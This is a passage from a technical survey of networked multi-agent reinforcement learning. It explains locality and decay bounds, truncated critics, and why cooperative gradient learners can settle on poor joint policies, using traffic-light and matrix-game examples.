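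$$|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s',a')|\;\le\;\sum_{t=k+1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\bar r\;=\;\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{k+1}$$

Qu, Wierman and Li call this the exponential decay property. It holds for any policies of this kind and needs no further assumption about the dynamics.

Without further assumptions, the bound can't be improved. Suppose agents form an endless line in which each agent's next state is a copy of its right-hand neighbour's current state, and the leftmost agent receives a reward of 1 whenever its state is 1. Its reward at step t is then the starting state of the agent t links away. Changing the starting state of every agent more than k links away from 0 to 1 raises the leftmost agent's Q-function by exactly γ^(k+1)/(1 − γ).

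Q_i is at most r̄/(1 − γ), so the worst error is a fraction γ^(k+1) of that maximum. The table shows how far an agent has to look to bring that fraction under 10%.

| Discount factor γ | Smallest k | Agents within k links on a line | Agents within k links on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 13 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 43 | 925 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 459 | 105,341 |

Discounting alone therefore gives little help to patient agents. No two lights on a 14×14 grid are more than 26 links apart, so at γ = 0.99 this bound doesn't let a light ignore any of the others. If cars take three steps to get from one light to the next, k falls to 76, which is still far more than 26.

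The required k is larger when agents react to their neighbours. If a light's action depends on its neighbours' current queues and also affects the next light's queue, influence can cross two links per step. At γ = 0.9, this raises the required k from 21 to 42.

### Weak coupling

The discounting bound allows influence to arrive at full strength however many agents it has passed through, but in many systems influence weakens along the way. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, measure the strength of each link by a coefficient C_ij, the most that changing agent j's current state can shift the probabilities of agent i's next state. They measure this shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions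 and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. C_ii covers changes in both agent i's state and its action.

Their condition is that each agent's coefficients add up to at most some ρ below 1. One way to see why this helps is to run two copies of the system side by side, with different distant agents but with the same random outcomes wherever possible. The probability that agent i differs between the copies at the next step is at most the sum, over agents j, of C_ij times the probability that j differs now. The largest of these probabilities therefore shrinks by a factor of ρ every step. By the time a difference from beyond k links can reach agent i, its probability is at most ρ^(k+1). With discounting, the bound becomes

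$$|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s',a')|\;\le\;\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma\rho}\,(\gamma\rho)^{k+1}$$

For example, let each agent on a line have a coefficient of 0.3 for itself and 0.15 for each neighbour, so that ρ = 0.6. At γ = 0.99, the factor (γρ)^(k+1) falls below 10% at k = 4, whereas γ^(k+1) does so only at k = 229. ρ also increases with the number of neighbours. On a grid with links of the same strength, each agent has four neighbours, so ρ rises to 0.9 and the required k to 19.

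Under the long-run average reward, any decay with distance must come from weak coupling, because no discounting shrinks late effects. On the copying line, the starting state of an agent d links away changes one of the leftmost agent's rewards by 1, d steps later. Discounting reduces that change to γ^d, but under the average-reward objective it still counts as 1 at any distance. Qu, Lin and colleagues show that average-reward problems of this kind can encode NP-hard puzzles such as graph colouring, so no decay property can hold for all of them. Under their condition, the decay property does hold, with a bound of ρ^(k+1) r̄/(1 − ρ). They also found decay in many randomly generated problems.

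Traffic lights fail the condition. If B can clear six cars per step, the queues that can follow a queue of twenty don't overlap with those that can follow an empty road, so B's coefficient for itself is already 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Influence may well fade with distance on real roads, but this theorem can't show that it does.

Qu, Wierman and Li offer a milder alternative for discounted rewards. If the effect of the starting state on each agent's own state and action shrinks like μ^t, the decay factor is γμ. If that effect on a light halves every ten minutes, or 60 steps, the required k at γ = 0.99 falls from 229 to 106, which is still too large to be useful on a 14×14 grid.

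### Learning with truncated Q-functions

The decay property lets each agent replace Q_i with a truncated Q-function, which takes only the states and actions in the agent's k-hop neighbourhood as input. For each input, the truncated function is a weighted average of Q_i over the possible states and actions of agents outside the neighbourhood. The values of Q_i being averaged differ from one another by at most the decay bound, so the truncation error is within that bound for any choice of weights.

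To improve its policy, agent i needs the team's Q-function, which is the average of all the agents' Q_j. But the truncated Q_j of an agent more than k links away doesn't depend on i's action, and a term that doesn't depend on i's action has no effect on the expected gradient. Agent i can leave all of these terms out:

$$\nabla_{\theta^i}J\;\approx\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i\mid s_i)\;\frac1n\sum_{j\,\text{within}\,k}\hat Q_j\Big]$$

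The scalable actor-critic algorithm of Qu, Wierman and Li uses this as follows:

1. The agents fix their policies and run the system for T steps. Each starts with a table of zeros for its truncated Q-function.
2. At every step, each agent collects the states and actions of its k-hop neighbourhood. It moves the matching table entry towards its own reward plus γ times the entry for the next step.
3. At the end of the run, each agent receives the table values that the agents within k links assign to each step of the run.
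4. It multiplies their sum at step t by γ^t/n and by the gradient of the log-probability of its own action, and adds up the results over all steps.
5. It moves its policy parameters in that direction, and the agents start again with smaller policy steps.

Each agent learns to predict its own reward, and the relevant predictions are added together, so the agents don't have to agree on anything, unlike those that use consensus steps. Message delays do little harm because the policies don't change during a run, so agents can match late messages to the right step afterwards. Once trained, the agents act without communicating. With k = 0, they exchange nothing, and the algorithm reduces to independent learners.

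For k above 1, agents have to exchange data with others beyond their direct neighbours. Qu, Wierman and Li acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in some applications.

They prove that the joint policy comes close to a stationary point. With high probability, the average squared gradient over M policy updates is at most the sum of a term that shrinks roughly like 1/√M and a truncation term proportional to ρ^(k+1), where ρ is the decay factor. The proof requires smooth gradients and long enough runs. It also requires that, from any starting point and under any policy, every combination of states and actions in a neighbourhood has some minimum probability of occurring after a fixed number of steps.

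The constants in the bound are far too large for choosing k in practice. If discounting is the only source of decay, the truncation term is 12γ^(k+1)/(1 − γ)² times the largest possible squared gradient. At γ = 0.9, this term exceeds the largest possible squared gradient until k reaches 67, so the bound is uninformative for smaller k. The theorem is more useful for showing that the error shrinks by a constant factor with each extra hop.

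The cost of each extra hop also multiplies. With two states and two actions per agent, a table for a neighbourhood of m agents has 4^m entries:

| k | Entries on a line | Entries on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 67 million |
| 3 | 16,384 | about 10^15 |

The agents have to visit every entry often enough to learn its value, so the number of samples grows in step with the table.

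Small neighbourhoods did well in experiments. Qu, Wierman and Li first tested a line of eight agents with γ = 0.7, where only agent 1 can earn a reward. It earns 1 whenever its state is 1, which happens if agent 2 was in state 1 a step earlier. When agents 2 to 7 choose action 1, they reach state 1 with certainty if their right-hand neighbour is in state 1, and with 80% probability if not. The best policy is for every agent to always choose action 1. Results improved as k rose from 0 to 7, but only slightly beyond k = 1. The shortfall from the best policy shrank exponentially up to about k = 4, after which noise and the growing tables hid any further gain.

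An agent more than k links from agent 1 receives only zeros from its neighbourhood, so it never learns. With k = 1, only agent 2 learns to help, but agent 2 already reaches state 1 at least 80% of the time. Each increase of k by one lets one more agent learn and cuts the remaining shortfall to about a fifth of its size, because a right-hand neighbour changes the probability by only 0.2. The fast decay in this experiment therefore comes from weak coupling, and a discount factor of 0.7 would allow much slower decay.

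The second test used a 6×6 grid of wireless users who share access points with their neighbours. If two users send to the same point at once, neither packet gets through. Learners with k = 1 or 2 delivered more packets than independent learners, and k = 2 was only slightly better than k = 1. Both also beat a version of ALOHA, a classic protocol in which users send at random, even though that version was given each point's success rate and the learners were not. This test also used γ = 0.7, so neither experiment shows how small k can be for agents that give more weight to future rewards.

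### Acting on information from k links away

All these agents act only on their own state. Even the best joint policy of that kind may yield less reward than one in which every agent sees the full state. In *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2022) asked how much reward is lost if each agent sees only the states of agents within k links. Their benchmark is the best central policy, in which every agent sees the full state but still randomises its actions independently.

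Their objective adds a bonus for randomness, equal to a weight τ times the entropy of the joint policy. They prove that some k-hop policy comes within

$$\frac{\bar r\,(4-3\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)(4-5\gamma)}\cdot\frac{1}{(k+1)^{\mu}}$$

of the best central policy. The exponent μ grows as links get weaker and as τ gets larger. The theorem requires γ below 0.8, coupling coefficients that sum to less than ½ for each agent, and a τ above a certain minimum.

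That minimum is so high that the result has little bearing on tasks in which the agents' choices matter. With three agents, two actions each, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.5, τ has to be at least 217 for the gap to halve whenever k + 1 doubles. The bonus for choosing at random is then about 450 per step, while the team reward is at most 1. The paper's results imply that the best central policy picks each action with a probability between 49.94% and 50.06%. Three agents that choose by coin toss come within 0.005 of that policy. The theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only once k reaches 33.

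The learning algorithm in the same paper, localised policy iteration, is more promising than its theory. In each round, the agents estimate truncated Q-functions under their current policies. Each agent then adds up the estimates in its neighbourhood and shifts probability towards actions with higher totals, using fixed default states for agents it can't see. Zhang, Qu and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, the algorithm approaches the best central policy up to an error that shrinks polynomially as k grows. They also simulated a process spreading over a network, designed so that the best policy depends on distant agents, and the algorithm performed well even with γ above 0.8.

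### When a larger neighbourhood makes learning worse

A table soon becomes too large even for k = 2, so agents need a more compact critic. Zhang, Shi and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on the long-run average reward, give each agent a linear critic with a fixed number of features of its k-hop neighbourhood. They point out that a truncated table is already a linear critic for the whole network. Its features simply group together all global situations that look the same from within k links. Compressing the table further adds a second, separate error:

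- **Localisation error** comes from ignoring agents beyond k links. It is at most of order ρ^(k+1), where ρ is the coupling sum from the weak-coupling condition.
- **Approximation error** comes from describing the neighbourhood with too few features.
- **Sampling error** comes from limited data. For fixed policies it shrinks roughly like 1/√T after T samples.

Increasing k reduces the first error but can increase the second, because the same number of features has to describe more agents. More samples reduce only the third.

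In their algorithm, the critic and actor both update at every step of a single uninterrupted run. Zhang, Shi and colleagues prove that, with suitably shrinking step sizes, the smallest expected squared gradient reached during training is at most of order

$$T^{-(1-a)}+\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}^2+\rho^{2(k+1)}$$

where a, which must lie between ¾ and 1, sets how fast the actor's step size shrinks. Halving the first term therefore takes more than 16 times as many samples. With ρ = 0.6, each extra hop cuts the last term to 36% of its previous size. The proof assumes weak coupling, critic parameters that stay bounded, and a system that forgets its starting state at a uniform rate under every policy. A small gradient still doesn't guarantee a good joint policy, as two counterexamples in the paper show.

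They illustrated the trade-off with a simulated network of maintenance units. Each unit is healthy or unhealthy and chooses at each step whether to intervene. Its reward is higher when it is healthy and lower when it intervenes, and its health also depends on its neighbours' health and previous actions. The networks were lines of 8 to 64 units and square grids of 9 to 64. Every run had 3,000 training steps and then 300 test steps, and each result averages twelve runs over four network sizes.

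On lines with 16 features per critic, the reward per agent was 0.676 at k = 1 but 0.392 at k = 3. The second average has a wide margin of ±0.148, which suggests that some runs learned well and others hardly at all. With 32 features, k = 3 caught up with k = 1. On grids, where neighbourhoods grow faster, k = 2 and k = 3 stayed near 0.058 with 16 features and needed 64 to catch up with k = 1.

Critics with full tables did worst, with rewards near 0.058 on grids and at most 0.369 on lines, because the agents had only 3,000 steps to fill large tables. Each unit has eight combinations of health, previous action and current action, so a table for k = 1 has 512 entries on a line and 32,768 on a grid.

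Larger neighbourhoods eventually matched the performance of k = 1 but never exceeded it. The simulation therefore shows the drawbacks of a large k but does not include a task that needs one. Small neighbourhoods may also be enough more often than the decay bounds suggest, because those bounds limit the error in the Q-function, not in the choice of action. For example, a distant traffic jam might lower the value of all of a light's actions by about the same amount, which leaves the best action unchanged.

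### Ignoring variables as well as agents

Even a nearby agent's state can contain details that don't matter. In *Causality Meets Locality* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), each agent learns which variables in its neighbourhood affect which others. The agent starts with the parts of its own state that directly affect its reward. It then adds the variables one link away that affect those parts, then the variables two links away that affect these, and so on up to k links. Its critic uses only the variables selected this way.

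Dropping irrelevant state variables can make an agent's table much smaller. In a line of five agents, each with four binary state variables and two actions, the middle agent's full table covers everyone within two links and has about 34 million entries. If only one state variable per agent matters, 1,024 entries are enough. Liang and colleagues prove that dropping the other variables at most doubles the bound on the truncation error, and that simplifying the policies in the same way at most triples it.

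The agents must first learn the causal links from data. The number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of variables in the neighbourhood, and with the inverse square of the weakest link's strength. The guarantee also relies on faithfulness, a standard assumption in causal discovery that real effects never cancel each other exactly, which would hide them in the data.

Learned structure also helps agents adapt to a new environment. In this method, all environments share the same causal links and equations and differ only in a hidden factor for each agent, like the same streets in dry and icy weather. The agents train in several environments, estimate the hidden factors in each, and learn policies that take these factors as input. In a new environment, they collect a few runs, estimate the new factors, and use the existing policies without further training. In tests on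 two benchmarks, these agents adapted quickly and clearly outperformed agents that started from scratch.

The theory bounds the average squared gradient, with error terms for truncation, for imperfect estimates of the hidden factors, and for the number M of training environments. The last term shrinks like 1/√M, so halving it takes four times as many environments. The theory doesn't cover changes to the network itself. If the city opens a new road between two lights, the causal links change and the agents must relearn them.

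### Where locality breaks down

Long-range interactions are the most obvious problem. A navigation app that diverts drivers across a city connects junctions many links apart within a single step. The model can represent this only by adding links, which soon leaves few agents far apart. If every light on the 14×14 grid both affects the app and reacts to it, the app becomes a hub, and all the lights lie within two links of one another. If every pair of agents is linked, each agent's one-hop neighbourhood contains the whole team. Qu, Wierman and Li expect dense networks to need additional structural assumptions.

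Occasional long-range links are easier to handle. The same paper describes a 2021 extension by Lin and colleagues in which new links form at random at every step, with a probability that falls exponentially with distance, and a weaker form of decay still holds. Networks whose links change arbitrarily remain an open problem.

Rewards can also be impossible to split into local parts. If the goal is to minimise the longest queue in a city, the team reward depends on every junction. No traffic light has its own reward to predict, and a distant queue can affect the team reward immediately, so discounting doesn't reduce its influence. A shared budget causes a similar problem. If charging stations draw on one limited power supply, each station's choice restricts all the others in the same step.

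The dynamics may not factor either, because the product formula requires agents' next states to be independent given the current states and actions. Traffic violates this, since every car that happens to leave A also arrives on the road to B. The discounting bound still holds, because a change at A still spreads only one link per step. The weak-coupling bound needs a new proof, because its coefficients are defined for each agent's randomness separately.

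## Why can cooperative learners settle on a poor joint policy?

Gradient learning can leave cooperative agents with a joint policy far worse than the best one because each agent judges its own actions against what its teammates are currently doing. This could happen to two neighbouring traffic lights even if they had access to the full state, the exact value of every joint action and unrestricted communication, so it does not require sampling error, slow averaging or truncation.

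### A trap for two agents

Zhang, Shi and colleagues show the problem in a game with a single state. Suppose each of two lights can run a long cycle (a) or a short one (b), and traffic flows only if the two match. The team's reward is:

| | Agent 2 chooses a | Agent 2 chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses a | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses b | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that agent 1 chooses a, and q the probability that agent 2 does. The agents randomise independently, so the expected reward and its derivatives are

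$$J(p,q)=2pq+(1-p)(1-q)=1-p-q+3pq,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p}=3q-1,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q}=3p-1$$

Each agent gains from choosing action a more often only if the other already chooses it more than a third of the time.

Under projected gradient ascent, each agent moves its probability by a small step size η times its derivative, and stops at 0 or 1. Adding and subtracting the two updates gives

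$$p+q-\tfrac23\;\leftarrow\;(1+3\eta)\left(p+q-\tfrac23\right),\qquad p-q\;\leftarrow\;(1-3\eta)(p-q)$$

The two probabilities approach each other while their sum moves away from 2/3. If the sum starts below 2/3, it keeps falling. Even if p reaches 0 first, q is below 1/3 at that point and falls to 0 as well. Both agents end up always choosing b, for a reward of 1 instead of 2. The starting points with p + q < 2/3 form a right triangle with two sides of length 2/3, so they cover 2/9, or about 22%, of the square of possible starts.

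For example, let p = 0.5 and q = 0.1. Agent 2's derivative is 0.5, so at first it chooses a more often. But agent 1's derivative is −0.7, so its probability of choosing a falls faster than agent 2's rises.

A central learner that chooses joint actions avoids this trap. It can assign any probability to each pair of actions, and its expected reward is 2x_aa + x_bb, where x_aa and x_bb are the probabilities of the two matching pairs. Starting from x_bb = 1, moving 1% of the probability to (a, a) raises the reward from 1 to 1.01. The reward is linear in these probabilities, so every such shift helps, and the learner can continue until x_aa = 1.

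Independent agents can't make that shift. If each chooses a 1% of the time, then in 10,000 steps they both choose it only once on average and mismatch 198 times, so the average reward drops to 0.9803. Raising both probabilities together improves on the original reward only once they exceed 2/3. The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it gives no information about the better outcome above 2/3.

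The game simplifies the networked model, in which each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action, so Zhang, Shi and colleagues add a version that fits the model. Each of two agents can stay at home and earn 1 per step, or leave for a meeting point where it earns nothing. If both are there, each usually moves on to a state where it earns 10 and then returns home. The team earns 6.18 per step if both always try to leave and 1.87 if both always try to stay. But they prove that gradient learning converges to staying at home whenever both agents start with a small enough probability of leaving. This happens because an agent that leaves alone gives up its reward to wait for a teammate that rarely comes.

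### A zero Nash gap

The Nash gap of a joint policy is the most that one agent could add to the team's reward by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs:

$$\text{Nash gap}(\pi)=\max_i\left(\max_{\tilde\pi^i}J(\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i})-J(\pi)\right)$$

Here π^{−i} stands for the policies of all agents except i. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy with a gap of zero.

Always choosing (b, b) has a Nash gap of zero, because the reward falls from 1 to 0 if only one agent switches to a, but the team earns 1 less than it could. The gap is also zero at p = q = 1/3, where the expected reward is only 2/3, because when one agent chooses a with probability 1/3, the other agent's choice doesn't change the expected reward. The method of Xiong and Singh guarantees a small Nash gap, which doesn't rule out a poor joint policy.

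### When an agent can't see the state it influences

With partial observability, a zero gradient doesn't even guarantee a zero Nash gap. In another example by Zhang, Shi and colleagues, agent 2 has three possible states, L, M and R, and no choice of action. The team earns 1 when agent 2 is in L or R and nothing when it is in M. Agent 1 moves agent 2 around without seeing where it is:

| Agent 2's state | Next state if agent 1 picks "left" | Next state if agent 1 picks "right" |
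|---|---|---|
| L | L | M |
| M | L | R |
| R | M | R |

Let p now be the probability that agent 1 picks left. In the long run, agent 2 spends p/(1 − p) times as long in L as in M, and (1 − p)/p times as long in R as in M. The long-run average reward is therefore

$$J(p)=1-\frac{1}{1+\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1-p}{p}}=\frac{1-2p(1-p)}{1-p(1-p)}$$

At p = 1/2, agent 2 spends a third of its time in each state, so the reward is 2/3. The gradient there is zero. Picking left has an advantage of 1/3 in L, 0 in M and −1/3 in R, and these cancel out because agent 1 can't tell the states apart. But the reward is 10/13, or about 0.77, at p = 1/4 and approaches 1 as p goes to 0 or 1, so the Nash gap at p = 1/2 is 1/3.

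However, p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, so the function has its minimum there. Gradient ascent from p = 0.49 or p = 0.51 moves away from this point and ends near the best reward. The example proves that a zero gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy, but it doesn't show that learning gets stuck at p = 1/2.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues also give a version in which agent 1's choice first enters its own state and reaches agent 2 one step later. This fits the networked model, where an agent's next state can't depend on a neighbour's current action. The reward function is the same and p = 1/2 is still a minimum, so the cancellation can occur in a proper network.

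Partial observability can also create poor local optima. In an example from *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026), a single agent can't distinguish its two states, left and right. Changing state costs 2, staying on the left costs 1 and staying on the right costs nothing. With γ = 0.8 and a 60% chance of starting on the left, always choosing left has a discounted cost of 5.4, and always choosing right has a cost of 1.2. Always choosing left is still a local optimum, and gradient ascent gets stuck there. A step to the right costs 2 and the return costs another 2, so occasional attempts only add to the cost. Because there is only one agent, the Nash gap is the full 4.2 difference between the two policies' costs.

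### Older examples of failed coordination

Researchers described these failures long before they studied learning on networks. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, examined pairs of agents that repeatedly play games with a common payoff. One is the climbing game:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
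| Agent 1: b | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1: c | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If both agents start by choosing at random, agent 1's actions earn −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 on average, and agent 2's earn −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so both prefer c. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how one agent then finds that b pays slightly more than c. In this table, agent 2 switches first, raising the payoff from 5 to 6. Agent 1 then switches to b as well, which raises the payoff to 7, and neither agent can improve on that by changing its action alone. If agent 2 chooses only between a and b, action a is agent 1's best choice only when agent 2 picks a more than 77% of the time.

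This is called relative overgeneralisation. An action looks good because it does reasonably well whatever the teammate chooses, while the action needed for the best outcome looks bad because it does well with only one of the teammate's choices. In the game with payoffs of 2 and 1, agents that started by tossing coins would have avoided this, because each would have picked the better action half the time, and it looks best if the teammate picks it more than a third of the time. A random start is less favourable when there are more actions. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a game with three actions in which the team earns 3 if both agents pick A and loses 6 if only one does. A looks best only if the teammate picks it more than 40% of the time, and a random teammate picks it 33% of the time.

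Claus and Boutilier's penalty game adds a choice between two equally good outcomes. The penalty k is zero or negative:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: a | 10 | 0 | k |
| Agent 1: b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1: c | k | 0 | 10 |

With a teammate that chooses actions at random, a and c each earn an average reward of (10 + k)/3 and b earns 2/3, so b looks best whenever k is below −8. In Claus and Boutilier's simulations, a harsher penalty made the agents less likely to reach either of the best outcomes. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses both games as tests and gives the same explanation for why agents favor the safe choice. A small deviation by one agent from the best pair of actions can greatly reduce the reward, while a deviation from the safe pair reduces it only slightly.

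Even agents that know a and c are the good actions can fail if one picks a and the other picks c. Each agent's choice is part of some optimal joint policy and only the combination is bad, so *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) treats this miscoordination as a separate problem.

Their survey also covers the non-stationarity that independent learners face. In the climbing game, action b is worth 0 to agent 1 while agent 2 plays c, but 7 once agent 2 switches to b. Exploration has a similar effect. If each of n agents tries a random action with probability ε, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With 20 agents and ε = 5%, this happens on 64% of steps, so on most steps an agent doesn't see how its action works with the policies its teammates would follow without exploring.

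### What messages can fix

Agents that receive messages about their teammates' actions can keep a value for each joint action. In the climbing game, such an agent stores 0 for (b, c) and 7 for (b, b), and both values stay correct when agent 2 changes its policy. Claus and Boutilier tested how much this helps in a game where two agents each choose between two actions and receive a reward of 10 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Agents that saw each other's actions coordinated only slightly faster than independent learners.

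An agent that learns the values of joint actions still has to choose its own action. It does this by weighting the joint values by how often its teammate has made each choice, which gives roughly the average that an independent learner would have learned directly. Even if an agent has learned that (a, a) yields a reward of 11 in the climbing game, a is still a bad response to a teammate that plays b. The networked actor-critic methods of 2018 have the same problem. Averaging critics gives every agent the team's values, but each actor still follows the derivative with respect to its own policy.

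| Failure | What communication can do |
|---|---|
| Mismatch between equally good outcomes | One message before acting, or a rule agreed in advance, removes it |
| Teammates change their policies | Messages about actions keep the values of joint actions valid, but the best response still moves |
| Teammates explore | Agents can report exploratory actions or agree when to explore |
| Relative overgeneralisation | Better value estimates leave it in place; agents have to change their policies together |

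*Negotiated Reasoning* (2023) distinguishes overgeneralisation when agents update their policies from overgeneralisation when they act. Two traffic lights that agree on a joint update overnight avoid the first kind, but they can still choose mismatched actions in the morning if each randomises separately.

### What policy gradients provably reach

The best-known guarantee concerns Markov potential games, which extend potential games to changing states. The potential tracks each agent's expected discounted reward instead of a single payoff. Teams with a shared reward still qualify, but traffic lights that are rewarded only for shortening their own queues generally don't, since shortening one light's queue can lengthen the next light's.

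Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, prove that agents reach an approximate Nash equilibrium if each simply follows the gradient of its own reward. Their argument has three steps:

1. The derivative of an agent's reward with respect to its own policy equals the derivative of the potential. The agents' separate updates therefore add up to one gradient step on the potential.
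2. The potential is smooth, so small enough steps keep raising it until its gradient is close to zero.
3. While the others' policies stay fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If it sees the full state and the starting states cover everything that matters, a zero gradient means its policy is optimal. No agent can then gain by changing alone.

The number of updates needed to bring the Nash gap down to ε is at most of order

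$$\frac{n\,\gamma\,D^2\,S\,A_{\max}\,\Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where n is the number of agents, S the number of states, A_max the largest number of actions any agent has and Φ_max the largest value of the potential. D measures how poorly the starting states cover the states that the agents visit. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)^5 alone is 10 billion. This bound is for exact gradients. With gradients estimated from samples, the count grows like 1/ε^6, so halving the permitted gap takes up to 64 times as many updates.

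Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) improve the bound for the natural policy gradient from 1/ε² to 1/ε in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*. They assume exact policy evaluation, and their rate depends on the difference in value between an agent's best and second-best actions.

The third step fails when agents cannot see the full state. In DeWeese and Qu's example, an agent that cannot tell two states apart faces a single-agent problem, yet following its gradient still leads it to a bad policy.

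Even where the proof holds, the learners may not reach the maximum of the potential, as Leonardos and colleagues point out. How much the team loses depends on the game. The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best joint policy, and *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) derives guarantees on it for Markov potential games. No guarantee of a fixed fraction of the best reward can hold for every team. If the pair (a, a) gives a reward of 1,000 instead of 2, then (b, b) is still an equilibrium with a reward of 1, though only about two in a million starting points lead to it. If every mismatch also carries a penalty of 1,000, that share rises back to 22%.

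### Rewarding randomness

One way to remove a trap is to add an entropy bonus to the objective, so that agents earn extra for randomising. In the two-cycle game, with a weight τ on the bonus, the agents maximise

$$J(p,q)+\tau\,[h(p)+h(q)],\qquad h(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = (3q − 1)/τ and the same equation with p and q swapped. For τ = 1, the only solution is p = q ≈ 0.80. The objective is then concave, so gradient ascent reaches this point from any starting point. The actual reward there is 1.33, higher than the 1 in the trap but well below 2.

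The weight makes a large difference:

| Weight τ | Where ascent can end | Team reward without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = q = 0 or p = q = 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.33 | p = q ≈ 0.998 | 1.99 |
| 1 | p = q ≈ 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 10 | p = q ≈ 0.51 | 0.76 |

The trap disappears at a weight of about 0.32, where the agents lose almost nothing, but with a weight of 10 they do worse than in the trap. Someone who didn't already know the payoffs would have no way to pick 0.33.

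Zhang, Shi and colleagues prove a general version. Their bonus gives the entropy in each local state a fixed weight, and the bonus as a whole has its own weight. If that overall weight exceeds L/ω_min, where L bounds the curvature of the team's reward and ω_min is the smallest weight on any local state, gradient learning converges to the best value of the objective with the bonus, up to errors from truncating and approximating the critic. The proof also assumes that every action keeps a minimum probability throughout learning. For a traffic light that distinguishes 20 queue lengths, ω_min is at most 1/20, so the overall weight must be more than 20L. Because the bonus has to be so strong, they describe it as a remedy but not a universal fix. The theorem gives no guarantee about the reward once the bonus is removed.

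Agents could start with a strong bonus and reduce it gradually. This works in the two-cycle game because p = q = 0.80 is outside the trap, and ascent from there reaches a reward of 2. It doesn't work in the climbing game because a strong bonus makes both agents nearly random, and each prefers c when its teammate acts randomly. As the bonus shrinks, they climb from c to b as before and end with a reward of 7 instead of 11. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) finds relative overgeneralisation in games with continuous actions too, and counters it with policies that spread probability over actions according to their estimated values.

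### Ignoring bad results

Optimistic learners attribute low rewards to their teammates' actions and value each of their own actions by the highest reward it has ever produced. In the climbing game, this gives agent 1's three actions values of 11, 7 and 6, and agent 2's values of 11, 7 and 5, so both agents choose a, the action valued at 11.

Lenient learners do this only at first and give low rewards more weight as training goes on. A little leniency can be enough to make both agents prefer a. Suppose each agent tries an action three times against a random teammate and keeps only the best result. For agent 1, the expected best result is 6.6 for a, 3.8 for b and 5.5 for c. For agent 2, it is 6.6, 5.4 and 3.5. With only two tries per action, agent 1 still prefers c.

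*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) applies optimism to actor-critic learners. In the climbing game, its method scored 275 per episode, or 11 in each of 25 rounds, while the three comparison methods scored between 150 and 175. In the penalty game, all four methods scored the maximum of 250 when there was no penalty. With k at −25 or lower, the optimistic method still scored 250, while the others scored 50, the score from always playing the safe action. These results fit the threshold of −8 calculated above.

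Optimistic agents overestimate actions whose rewards are random. Matignon and colleagues discuss a climbing game in which (b, b) pays a random amount that averages 7. If it pays 14 half the time and nothing otherwise, a fully optimistic agent gives b a value of 14 and prefers b to a. Optimism also doesn't help agents coordinate when two actions have equal values. In the penalty game, a and c both have a value of 10, so one agent may choose a while the other chooses c, and both ignore the resulting penalty.

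In all these tests, every agent receives the team's reward. On a network, an agent that was optimistic about its own reward might pursue good results at its neighbours' expense. It would have to be optimistic about an estimate of the team's reward instead. That estimate is an average built from messages, and the averaging may already have hidden rare good results.

### Shared randomness

Agents can also coordinate their random choices. If two lights receive the same list of random numbers before they start, they can use it at every step without communicating again. For example, both could choose a whenever the next number is below x and b otherwise. Their choices always match, and their expected reward is 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x, which rises steadily until x = 1.

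This works because both agents use the same parameter x. If each agent learned its own response to the random numbers, the trap would return. When both respond to every number with b, an agent that changes its response to some of the numbers on its own only produces mismatches. Shared random numbers therefore remove the trap only if the agents also update the shared rule together, for instance by averaging their estimates of how the team's reward changes with x.

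A joint policy that uses shared randomness is a correlated policy. Shared randomness makes learning easier but can't raise the best achievable reward, which a deterministic joint policy already reaches. A correlated equilibrium is a correlated policy from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Aiming for one isn't enough to avoid a poor joint policy, because always choosing (b, b) is also a correlated equilibrium.

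### Trying a joint policy for several steps

DeWeese and Qu combine correlated policies with longer trials. Their diagnosis is that the ordinary policy gradient is short-sighted. It values an action by taking it once and then returning to the current policy, so it misses plans that pay off only after several consecutive changes. In their k-step method, the team keeps a probability for every deterministic joint policy and learns as follows:

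1. The team draws one deterministic joint policy, and every agent follows its part for k steps.
2. The team draws again, follows the new joint policy for k steps, and so on.
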